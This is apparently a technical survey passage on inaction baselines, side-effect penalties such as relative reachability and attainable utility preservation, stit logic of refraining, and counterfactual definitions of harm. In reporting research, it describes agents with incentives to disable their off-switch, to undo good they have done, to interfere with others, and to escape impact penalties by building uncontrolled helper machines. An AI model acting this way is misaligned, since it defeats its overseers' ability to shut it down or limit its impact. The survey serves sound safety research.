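A program that is penalized for each action may perform poorly for reasons other than the penalty. In the diabetes test by Mguni and colleagues, two programs that learned through a penalty to stay within the insulin budget gave too little insulin and kept blood sugar in range only 11–12% of the time. A related program without the penalty did so only 12.6% of the time. Mguni and colleagues conclude that the learning method, which made few updates in the time allowed, may explain the failure.

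The opposite error is to leave out the no-op. Suppose a doctor's model lists two drugs for a cold, one worth −1 to the patient because of its side effects and the other worth −3. A doctor following the model would give the first drug, although giving neither is worth 0. The standard pole-balancing task also lacks a no-op. Its only actions are to push the cart left or right, so Watson and colleagues had to add a wait action.

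A model can also allow a program to do nothing, but not to leave out just one part of an action. In a simulated running task, Mguni and colleagues gave programs two controls and a limited number of interventions. The program that set both controls together used two interventions each time it acted, so it could act in only half as many steps as the program that could leave one control alone.

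## Using inaction as the baseline for measuring side effects

Doing nothing can also be a baseline for judging the other options. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward covers only the box and the time taken, the robot walks into the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need one for lamps, wet paint and everything else the robot could damage. Early logicians faced a similar difficulty, called the frame problem, because they had to list everything an action leaves unchanged.

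A *side-effect penalty* avoids the list. At each step, the designer subtracts a charge for how far the world has moved from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between them, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The weight can be set so that the agent still makes changes the task requires. Suppose walking around the vase reduces the reward by 1, making an omelette adds 50, and a broken vase and broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5. With any $\beta$ between 2 and 100, the robot walks around the vase and still makes the omelette.

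The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Researchers have proposed four main baselines:

| Baseline | The world it describes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent started | interference |
| Agent absence | the world if nobody had ever switched the agent on | offsetting |
| Episode of no-ops | the world if the agent had given no command since the start | offsetting |
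| One-step no-op | the world if the agent had given no command at the last step only | misses delayed effects |

### The starting state

Comparing the world with its starting state works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes unrelated to its task, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

One demonstration uses a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right at each step, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. If the agent is penalized for making the starting state unreachable, it can therefore reduce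 its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person eats the sushi.

### Agent absence

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the agent on. They worry that a very powerful AI system with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, might seize the world's resources to pursue it. They give the system the utility function $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They also cap $u$ at a level the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that an enormous number of paperclips cannot justify an enormous impact.

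Armstrong and Levinstein make "never switched on" a definite event by imagining that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. The system compares its forecasts given $X$ and given $\lnot X$. They use ordinary conditioning for simplicity, but note that a counterfactual might be preferable. If the gas affects nothing except the signal, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, as they do when doctors choose treatments by tossing a coin.

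The two worlds will differ in the position of almost every atom, so the comparison needs a coarser description. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a list $V$ of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures of impact is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values $v$:

$$R=\max_{v}\left|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid\lnot X)\right|$$

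Only predictable effects count. In one of the paper's examples, the system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which happens to decide a close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so the choice of breakfast barely changes either candidate's predicted chance of winning.

A baseline in which the agent is absent differs from one in which it takes a series of no-ops, because people react to a machine that fails to start. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the designers would probably try to switch it on again, in which case the agent would soon be present in the baseline too. They suggest sealing the system in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. Its existence then makes less difference, and any visible impact comes from its decisions.

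### An episode of no-ops

In an MDP with a no-op action, the designer can instead simulate no-ops from the start of the episode up to the present. The person eats the sushi in that simulation too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

In a second gridworld, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose there are 15 such steps, each with a penalty of 2. The agent scores 50 − 30 = 20 if it leaves the vase off the belt, but 50 − 6 = 44 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after three steps. Krakovna and colleagues call it *offsetting* when the agent collects its reward and then undoes the good it has done. A baseline of agent absence creates the same incentive, because the vase also breaks if nobody switches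 the agent on.

### A no-op in place of the last action

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) resets the baseline at each step, comparing the agent's last action with a no-op taken from the state just before it. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, a no-op leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would only add a penalty. A no-op always has a penalty of zero.

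This baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *onto* the belt. The vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline.

The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates two futures, one in which the agent takes its action and then only no-ops, and one in which it takes only no-ops, and compares them. The vase breaks in the first but not in the second, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, weighting the comparison $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. A lasting effect that begins $n$ steps later therefore counts $\gamma^n$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is 81% for a delay of two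 steps and 12% for a delay of 20.

### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation from the baseline is by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase gets the same score as breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

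$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r=1$, reachability is the probability of ever getting there, and with a lower $\gamma_r$ a longer journey also reduces it. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline $s'$:

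$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(\mathrm{Reach}(s';y)-\mathrm{Reach}(s;y),\,0\right)$$

Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, which has four states. In the baseline both vases are intact, and the agent could still reach all four states. Suppose it breaks the first vase, and take $\gamma_r=1$:

| State | Reachable from the baseline | Reachable after the action | Loss |
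|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The action leaves two of the four states within reach, so relative reachability is 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent breaks the second vase as well, only one state remains and the deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent therefore still has a reason to avoid breaking the second vase after breaking the first.

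### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for some other goal the agent might have had. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best discounted total of the $i$-th auxiliary reward that the agent could collect after taking $a$ in $s$. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises any change in these totals compared with the no-op:

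$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=\mathcal{R}(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ is the weight.

The method does not require the designer to know which goals matter. Spilled paint gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects.

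AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. AUP includes gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. This counts as a gain relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it.

Delay can also shrink the penalty for disabling an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 before weighting and scaling. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 for the value $\gamma=0.996$ that Turner and colleagues used.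 A rollout restores most of that difference, because the agent stays on in one simulated future and is off in the other.

### What the gridworlds found

Krakovna and colleagues compared every combination of three baselines and several deviation measures, leaving out agent absence. They rescaled performance so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the behaviour that the gridworld tests for. In a third gridworld, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which it can never be recovered. These are the results for relative reachability with $\gamma_r=0.99$, averaged over 20 runs:

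| | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | good | near 1 |
| Episode of no-ops | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| One-step no-op, with rollouts | near 1 | good | near 1 |

On both belts, a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. The agent without a penalty usually left the sushi alone because it had no reason to touch it, while the starting-state baseline gave the agent a reason to. For the box, the choice of deviation measure determined the result. The measure based on returning to the baseline state scored 0 with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction is irreversible and so receives the maximum penalty.

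The version of relative reachability with $\gamma_r=1$ passed the vase test even when its baseline was a whole episode of no-ops. Taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty in this version because the agent could still put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset by doing so. But this version doesn't penalize any reversible change.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

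| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, one-step no-op with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, episode of no-ops | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
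| Relative reachability, episode of no-ops | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the one-step baseline and penalised gains.

This evidence is early and comes from tiny worlds built to expose particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agents a perfect simulator for the no-ops. For each penalty and gridworld, they chose the weight $\beta$ that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who had that measure in practice could use it as the reward. The experiments therefore show which incentives each penalty creates, but not that a designer could find a suitable weight in a new environment.

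### The open door and future tasks

Rollouts do not catch every delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the one-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the door stays open in the rollout. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door would take time without reducing the penalty.

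They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. In that baseline the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But this brings back the risk of offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that closing the door is itself a welcome form of offsetting. Undoing a change soon after making it is often harmless, but undoing it years later may hurt people who have come to rely on it. A compromise is to compare the agent's plan with no-ops over the same limited period.

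The 2020 paper also replaces the penalty with a reward for *future tasks*. It assumes that after the current task, the agent will have to reach a randomly chosen goal state in the same environment. If the agent breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. But this reward alone leads to interference, because an agent that might need the sushi for a future task has a reason to take it from the person who is about to eat it.

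To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy so far. Both agents then head for the future goal, and the real agent receives its reward only once both have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, a deterministic environment gives a reward of

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the reference agent needs 5 steps to reach the goal. The real agent then gets a reward of 0.59 if it needs 5 steps or fewer, 0.43 if it needs 8, and 0 if it has made the goal impossible. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, as when the person has already eaten the sushi, the reward is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

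Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as present if, when the reward for the current task is zero, some policy earns more from the future-task reward than the baseline policy does. They prove that no such policy exists in a deterministic environment when the method includes the reference agent. In gridworld tests, the method led to interference without the reference agent and avoided both interference and side effects with it.

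"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" shows that, in deterministic environments, the future-task method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. In the 2018 experiments, an agent using discounted relative reachability, with an episode of no-ops as the baseline, took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, so an agent using the future-task method with that baseline may well do the same.

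### When the no-op is itself dangerous

The two no-op baselines and the reference agent in the future-task method all depend on a baseline policy, and the obvious choice, doing nothing, can have terrible results. If the driver of a car on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving car measured against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that is dangerous to interrupt.

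The problem is worse with AUP, because steering safely round the bend preserves abilities that a crash would destroy. AUP penalizes the agent for that difference, just as it does for avoiding shutdown. A designer who wants the car to accept shutdown but avoid a crash can't get both from the same comparison with a no-op.

The natural reply is to choose a better default, such as following the road. Some cars already have one, because they hand over to an automatic system when the driver gives no command. But "follow the road" makes sense only for driving, and a general method needs a default that works for any task. The 2020 paper takes the baseline policy as given. It also says that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, and need not be safe. On this view, a bad outcome that would have happened anyway isn't a side effect of the agent's action. That is reasonable for the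 person eating sushi, but much less so for a driver whose job is to keep hold of the wheel. (Whether such a default is also the right standard for harm to a person is a separate question.)

### Plans that do not last, and other machines

Stuart Armstrong has also argued that the one-step baseline can make an agent *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. In the open-door example, suppose the agent compares whole plans with doing nothing from now on, and updates "now" at each step. Inside the house, it prefers a plan that includes closing the door, because the vase would be safe if the agent stayed at home. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it no longer plans to close the door, even though while inside it would have given up some reward for a door that closes itself.

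AUP as Turner and colleagues define it avoids this conflict. Its penalty depends only on the present state and action, so subtracting it from the reward gives a new MDP, in which a policy that is best at the start remains best later. This consistency does not protect the vase, however, because the agent never plans to close the door.

Armstrong's other argument, which Naiff and Goel summarise, concerns *subagents*. Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could do. An agent that must not become more powerful can build a second machine that it does not control, and let that machine pursue the goal. The agent's own abilities barely change, so its penalty is small. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

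This loophole weakens penalties on gains in ability, but building a helper does not get around a rule against losing abilities. This is an advantage of relative reachability, which penalises only losses. But Naiff and Goel point out that such a penalty allows the agent to gain power, and a sufficiently powerful agent can change a great deal while keeping every state reachable. The loophole is less of a problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, because air pressure and share prices describe the world regardless of who changes them. However, their approach depends on the designer choosing variables that reflect the changes people care about.

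### Choosing the weight, and doing nothing about a person in danger

Even with a good baseline, an agent can be useless if the penalty's weight is too high, or dangerous if it is too low. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn any auxiliary reward. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the net reward was therefore $1-\lambda$, and the agent never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1. A cautious designer can start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may go straight from useless to harmful as the weight falls, and that people may not notice harm that takes a long time to appear.

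*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that control how often errors occur, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows other scoring functions in place of the $Q$ values. It still compares each action with a baseline action that the designer has to choose.

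The one-step baseline remains in use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their penalty resembles AUP but counts only losses. They also reward the agent for improving another person's prospects compared with a no-op, and they estimate that improvement by putting the agent in the person's position.

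| Rewards | Empty vat: share left intact | Person in the vat: share rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Task, penalty and concern for the other person | 99.2% | 99.8% |

With the task reward alone, the agent rescued people only because the vat was in its way. The penalty protected empty vats, but it also made the agent leave people trapped. Since inaction always has a penalty of zero, a side-effect penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent harm it did not cause. The designer has to supply that reason separately, as Tong and colleagues did.

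### A baseline value in place of a baseline state

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with what would happen without the agent. The *baseline value* $V^{\varnothing}$ is the expected return, measured by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done damage overall. But a robot that breaks one vase also falls below the baseline value, so a second reference point is needed to measure how serious the damage is.

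They call it the *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$. It is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want and has the simplest possible description. In the building game Minecraft, for example, it might be a world of randomly chosen blocks where a city would otherwise have stood. Performance $V$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic*, for a number $\eta$ from 0 to 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

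So $\eta$ is roughly the share of existing and expected benefits that the agent has destroyed. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases.

Using a value instead of a state as the baseline changes which actions count against the agent. A side-effect penalty penalizes a large change, such as curing a disease, even if people welcome it. With a value as the baseline, an agent that cures a disease ends up above it. However, calculating the baseline value requires the designer's true preferences, and designers use side-effect penalties because they can't write those preferences down. The definition is therefore useful for theoretical analysis but doesn't provide a reward for training.

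In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state that people have already brought about, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make without the agent. The agent can choose "stay", which keeps the state as it is and, in this model, also stops people from improving it. A deployed agent that does nothing, always choosing "stay", would therefore earn only 4.1. It would lose almost half of the baseline value, which makes it 0.47-catastrophic.

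## Representing refraining, omission and harm

An agent that always chooses to stay put can leave people much worse off than if nobody had deployed it. We can't tell from a list of its actions whether it refrained from helping them or whether it harmed them.

Suppose a patient goes without an antibiotic one night. The doctor on duty did not give it, but neither did the hospital's cleaner. The doctor may have been unable to give it because the cupboard was empty, or she may have been able to and refrained.

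An action set, together with a log of what the agent did, records the first two facts. If "give the drug" isn't in the log, the doctor did not give it, and if it isn't in the set, she could not. But a no-op in the log may come from a default policy that acted while she was still thinking, rather than from her decision. People usually refrain from bringing about a *result*, such as the patient getting the drug tonight. To tell whether the doctor refrained from that, we need to know which of her actions would have guaranteed the result, and whether it would have happened whatever she did. The labels in an action set don't contain this information.

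### Choices as sets of histories

In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed a logic that can express refraining, called *stit* for "sees to it that". *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) starts from a tree of moments in which each moment has one past and many possible futures. A *history* is one complete branch of the tree. An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories that pass through it into non-overlapping cells. The agent picks a cell, and chance or other people determine which history in that cell comes about. A cell is like a row of a decision table, and its histories are like the possible outcomes in that row.

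An agent may have only one cell, and therefore no choice. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly are when asleep. With several agents, every combination of their choices must leave at least one history open, so no agent can block another's choice at the same moment.

Let $A$ stand for a result. An agent *deliberatively* sees to it that $A$, written $[d]A$, if two conditions hold:

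1. $A$ is true on every history in the cell she chooses, so her choice guarantees it.
2. $A$ is false on at least one history through the moment, so it was not settled anyway.

If $[c]A$ stands for the first condition alone and $\Diamond$ means "on at least one history through this moment", then

$$[d]A\leftrightarrow[c]A\land\Diamond\neg A$$

Belnap credits this operator to John Horty and, earlier, to Franz von Kutschera. An example from Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a course page on the logic, shows why the second condition matters. In the example, it rains on every history, so each of the agent's choices guarantees rain, but she doesn't see to it that it rains. For the same reason, someone who sees to it that an injured man gets a bandage doesn't thereby see to it that there is an injured man.

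Refraining is seeing to it that one does not see to the result:

$$[d]\neg[d]A$$

Suppose the doctor has three choices, and $A$ is "the patient gets the drug tonight":

| Choice | Histories it leaves open | Sees to $A$ | Refrains from seeing to $A$ | Sees to not-$A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug herself | he gets it and recovers; he gets it and does not | yes | no | no |
| Leave it to the night nurse | the nurse gives it; the nurse forgets | no | yes | no |
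| Lock the drug away | he recovers without it; he does not recover | no | yes | yes |

If the doctor leaves the drug to the nurse and the nurse remembers, the patient gets it even though the doctor refrained from seeing to it. The doctor refrains in both the second row, which is leaving alone, and the third, which is withholding. "Refrain" is therefore a poor entry in a list of options, just as "don't take the train" is, because it covers choices with different consequences.

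Under an older definition, from Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963, a person refrains from doing something if she is able to do it but doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* notes that the two definitions are provably equivalent in some systems, including Horty's. The difference between refraining and inaction may matter for duties. A sleeping doctor complies with a duty not to give the drug, but she can't comply with a duty to *refrain* from giving it, because refraining takes a choice. Someone can also violate a duty by refraining. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) describes refraining, in a phrase from earlier work on stit, as "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting".

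### Refraining from refraining

Could the doctor refrain from refraining without giving the drug? With the deliberative operator she could not, and the proof only needs to compare the cells at one moment:

1. Whether she sees to $A$ depends on which cell she chooses and on the full set of histories through the moment. The answer is therefore the same for every history in a cell. Call a cell a *doing cell* if she sees to $A$ by choosing it.
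2. She refrains if "she does not see to $A$" is true throughout her cell and false on some other history. This happens exactly when her cell is not a doing cell but the moment has one. Call such a cell a *refraining cell*.
3. She refrains from refraining if she sees to it that she does not refrain. By the reasoning in step 2, her cell is then not a refraining cell, but the moment has one.
4. If the moment has a refraining cell, it also has a doing cell, by step 2. Every other cell is then either a doing cell or a refraining cell.
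5. Her cell is not a refraining cell, so it is a doing cell. She sees to $A$.

The converse also holds. If she sees to $A$, then $A$ is false on some history. The cell with that history is not a doing cell, so it is a refraining cell. Her own cell is not, so she refrains from refraining. Therefore

$$[d]\neg[d]\neg[d]A\leftrightarrow[d]A$$

In the table, ruling out both ways of refraining leaves only giving the drug.

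It also follows that an agent can see to a result if and only if she can refrain from seeing to it. But she may still be unable to prevent it. If the cupboard has no lock, for example, the third row no longer applies. The doctor can still leave the drug to the nurse, but she can't see to it that the patient goes without the drug.

### When the decisive choice is in the past

Belnap and Perloff's original *achievement* operator applies to a present result when some earlier choice guaranteed that the result would hold at this instant. The result must not have been certain before that choice.

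Suppose that at noon a doctor either goes home or stays on the ward. If she stays, a patient may or may not arrive in the evening, and if he arrives, she can treat him or not. By midnight there are three ways in which she may not have treated him:

- She went home. She refrained, and the choice that guaranteed it was the one at noon.
- She stayed, he arrived, and she did not treat him. She refrained, and the decisive choice was in the evening.
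- She stayed and he never arrived. She did not treat him, but she did not refrain either, because staying left it open that she would treat him.

The third case shows that, with this operator, not doing something one might have done does not always count as refraining. It also shows that the proof is harder because doing and refraining can depend on choices at different moments, so comparing the cells at a single moment is no longer enough.

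Belnap reports that refraining from refraining still implies doing if there are no *Busy Choosers*, agents who make infinitely many real choices in a limited stretch of time. He gives a counterexample with a Busy Chooser but admits that he does not understand it intuitively. A more familiar Busy Chooser is a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes and could have dropped out at any of infinitely many moments, with no last one. No single choice guarantees that she finishes on time, so Belnap lets the whole chain of choices count. This complication doesn't arise in an MDP with steps of fixed length, because it has no Busy Choosers.

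### What the agent knows and intends

Neither operator represents what the agent knows or wants, and Belnap leaves intention out deliberately. If a doctor has two unlabelled syringes, one with the antibiotic and one with salt water, and picks the salt water, then by the definition she refrained from giving the antibiotic, because she could have picked the other syringe. But she had no way of knowing which syringe held the antibiotic. The walker with two berries had the same problem with "eat the blueberry".

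Later work adds the agent's knowledge. Jan Broersen's 2011 logic uses a knowledge operator to distinguish modes of guilt in criminal law, such as acting knowingly and acting recklessly. Horty and Eric Pacuit (2017) sort choices into types and say that an agent has the ability, in the sense that involves knowledge, to bring about a result if she knows that some type of action available to her guarantees it. "Use the syringe on the left" is such a type, but the doctor doesn't know that it guarantees the antibiotic. In 2021 Hein Duijf and colleagues showed that a stit logic with a knowledge operator can express this kind of ability without the types.

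Two agents can knowingly refrain from the same act with different intentions. One doctor may withhold a drug to spare the patient its side effects, and another because she wants him to die. To distinguish them, a model needs another operator for what the agent intends, and Broersen has proposed one.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A doctor who knowingly refrained may or may not have harmed someone. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely discussed definition of harm, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this definition into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*.

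They begin with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Patients survive at a rate of 80% with either treatment, since half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't affect recover by themselves. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Survive with treatment 1 | Survive with treatment 2 |
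|---|---|---|
| 500 who would survive untreated | 500 | 400 |
| 500 who would die untreated | 300 | 400 |
| All | 800 | 800 |

If only survival counts, the two treatments have the same expected utility. But treatment 2 kills 100 people who would have lived without it, and treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Their definition compares the action $a$ with a *default action* $\bar a$, which here is no treatment. Leaving out the background information that they also condition on, the harm of $a$ when the outcome is $y$ is

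$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the same person would have had under the default. The maximum keeps only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

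An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit. To make it averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility. With $\lambda=1$, treatment 2 would have to cure about 87% of patients to match treatment 1.

Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance enough cancels it. But if the default is to leave the investment alone, there is a 58% chance that cancelling makes Alice worse off, because she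 would have earned more than $80. The trade never makes her worse off, and an assistant with a $\lambda$ of about 12 or more chooses it.

The formula needs more information than survival rates. The harm of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is just as likely to kill a patient who would have survived untreated as one who would have died. The rates alone are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. How much harm a treatment does is a third-rung question in Pearl's sense, so Dawid's doubts about such questions apply here. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structural causal model, and give upper bounds on the harm for cases where it does not.

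### Batman keeps the golf clubs

*Harm* describes a case that the philosopher Ben Bradley uses to object to the counterfactual account. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him. But Batman seems merely to have failed to benefit him.

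Batman refrained from giving Robin the clubs, so refraining alone can't make an omission harmful. In Richens and colleagues' formula, harm depends on the default action. If the default is that Batman keeps the clubs, we compare his action with itself, and the harm is 0. If the default is that he gives them to Robin, he harms Robin by keeping them.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* $d$ instead, a level of well-being with which to compare the person's outcome. An action harms a person if

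- her outcome has a utility below $d$, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Under the second condition, a surgeon whose operation can bring only temporary relief has not harmed the patient. The patient remains below the default of full health, but no alternative would have caused a better outcome.

In the golf clubs example, Beckers and colleagues set the default $d$ to Robin's utility without the clubs, since nothing in the story entitles him to expect any, so Batman does not harm him by keeping them. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his longtime caddy, clubs at the start of every season. Then the default is plausibly that Robin gets the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Likewise, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a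 European country where nobody expects one.

The two kinds of default give the same answers so far, but they can come apart:

| Case | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare reaction that is worse than the illness. | She took the default action: no harm. | The patient is below the level of someone without the reaction: harm. |
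| A passer-by does not water a stranger's plants, and they die. | Passers-by do not water plants by default: no harm. | The owner is below the level of someone with live plants: harm. |

Beckers and colleagues use the first case to raise a good objection to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. Under that definition, anyone who takes the default action does no harm, however badly things turn out.

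The second case supports using a default action. Beckers and colleagues want to allow that someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't can cause harm. The default action can differ between the neighbour who promised and a passer-by who could also have watered the plants. But a default utility belongs to the owner of the plants, so it is the same whoever fails to water them. It can't be used to distinguish the neighbour from the passer-by unless the modeller leaves the passer-by out of the causal model.

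In a variant of the golf case by Duncan Purves, Batman takes a few swings to check the clubs for defects, likes the feel of them and keeps them. Had he not swung them, he would have given them to Robin. Swinging a club is an action, so a rule that omissions never harm doesn't resolve this case. If the default action is not swinging, the swing harms Robin, which seems wrong. With a default utility, the swing again does not harm Robin, because he had no claim to the clubs.

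### The option that the car did not have

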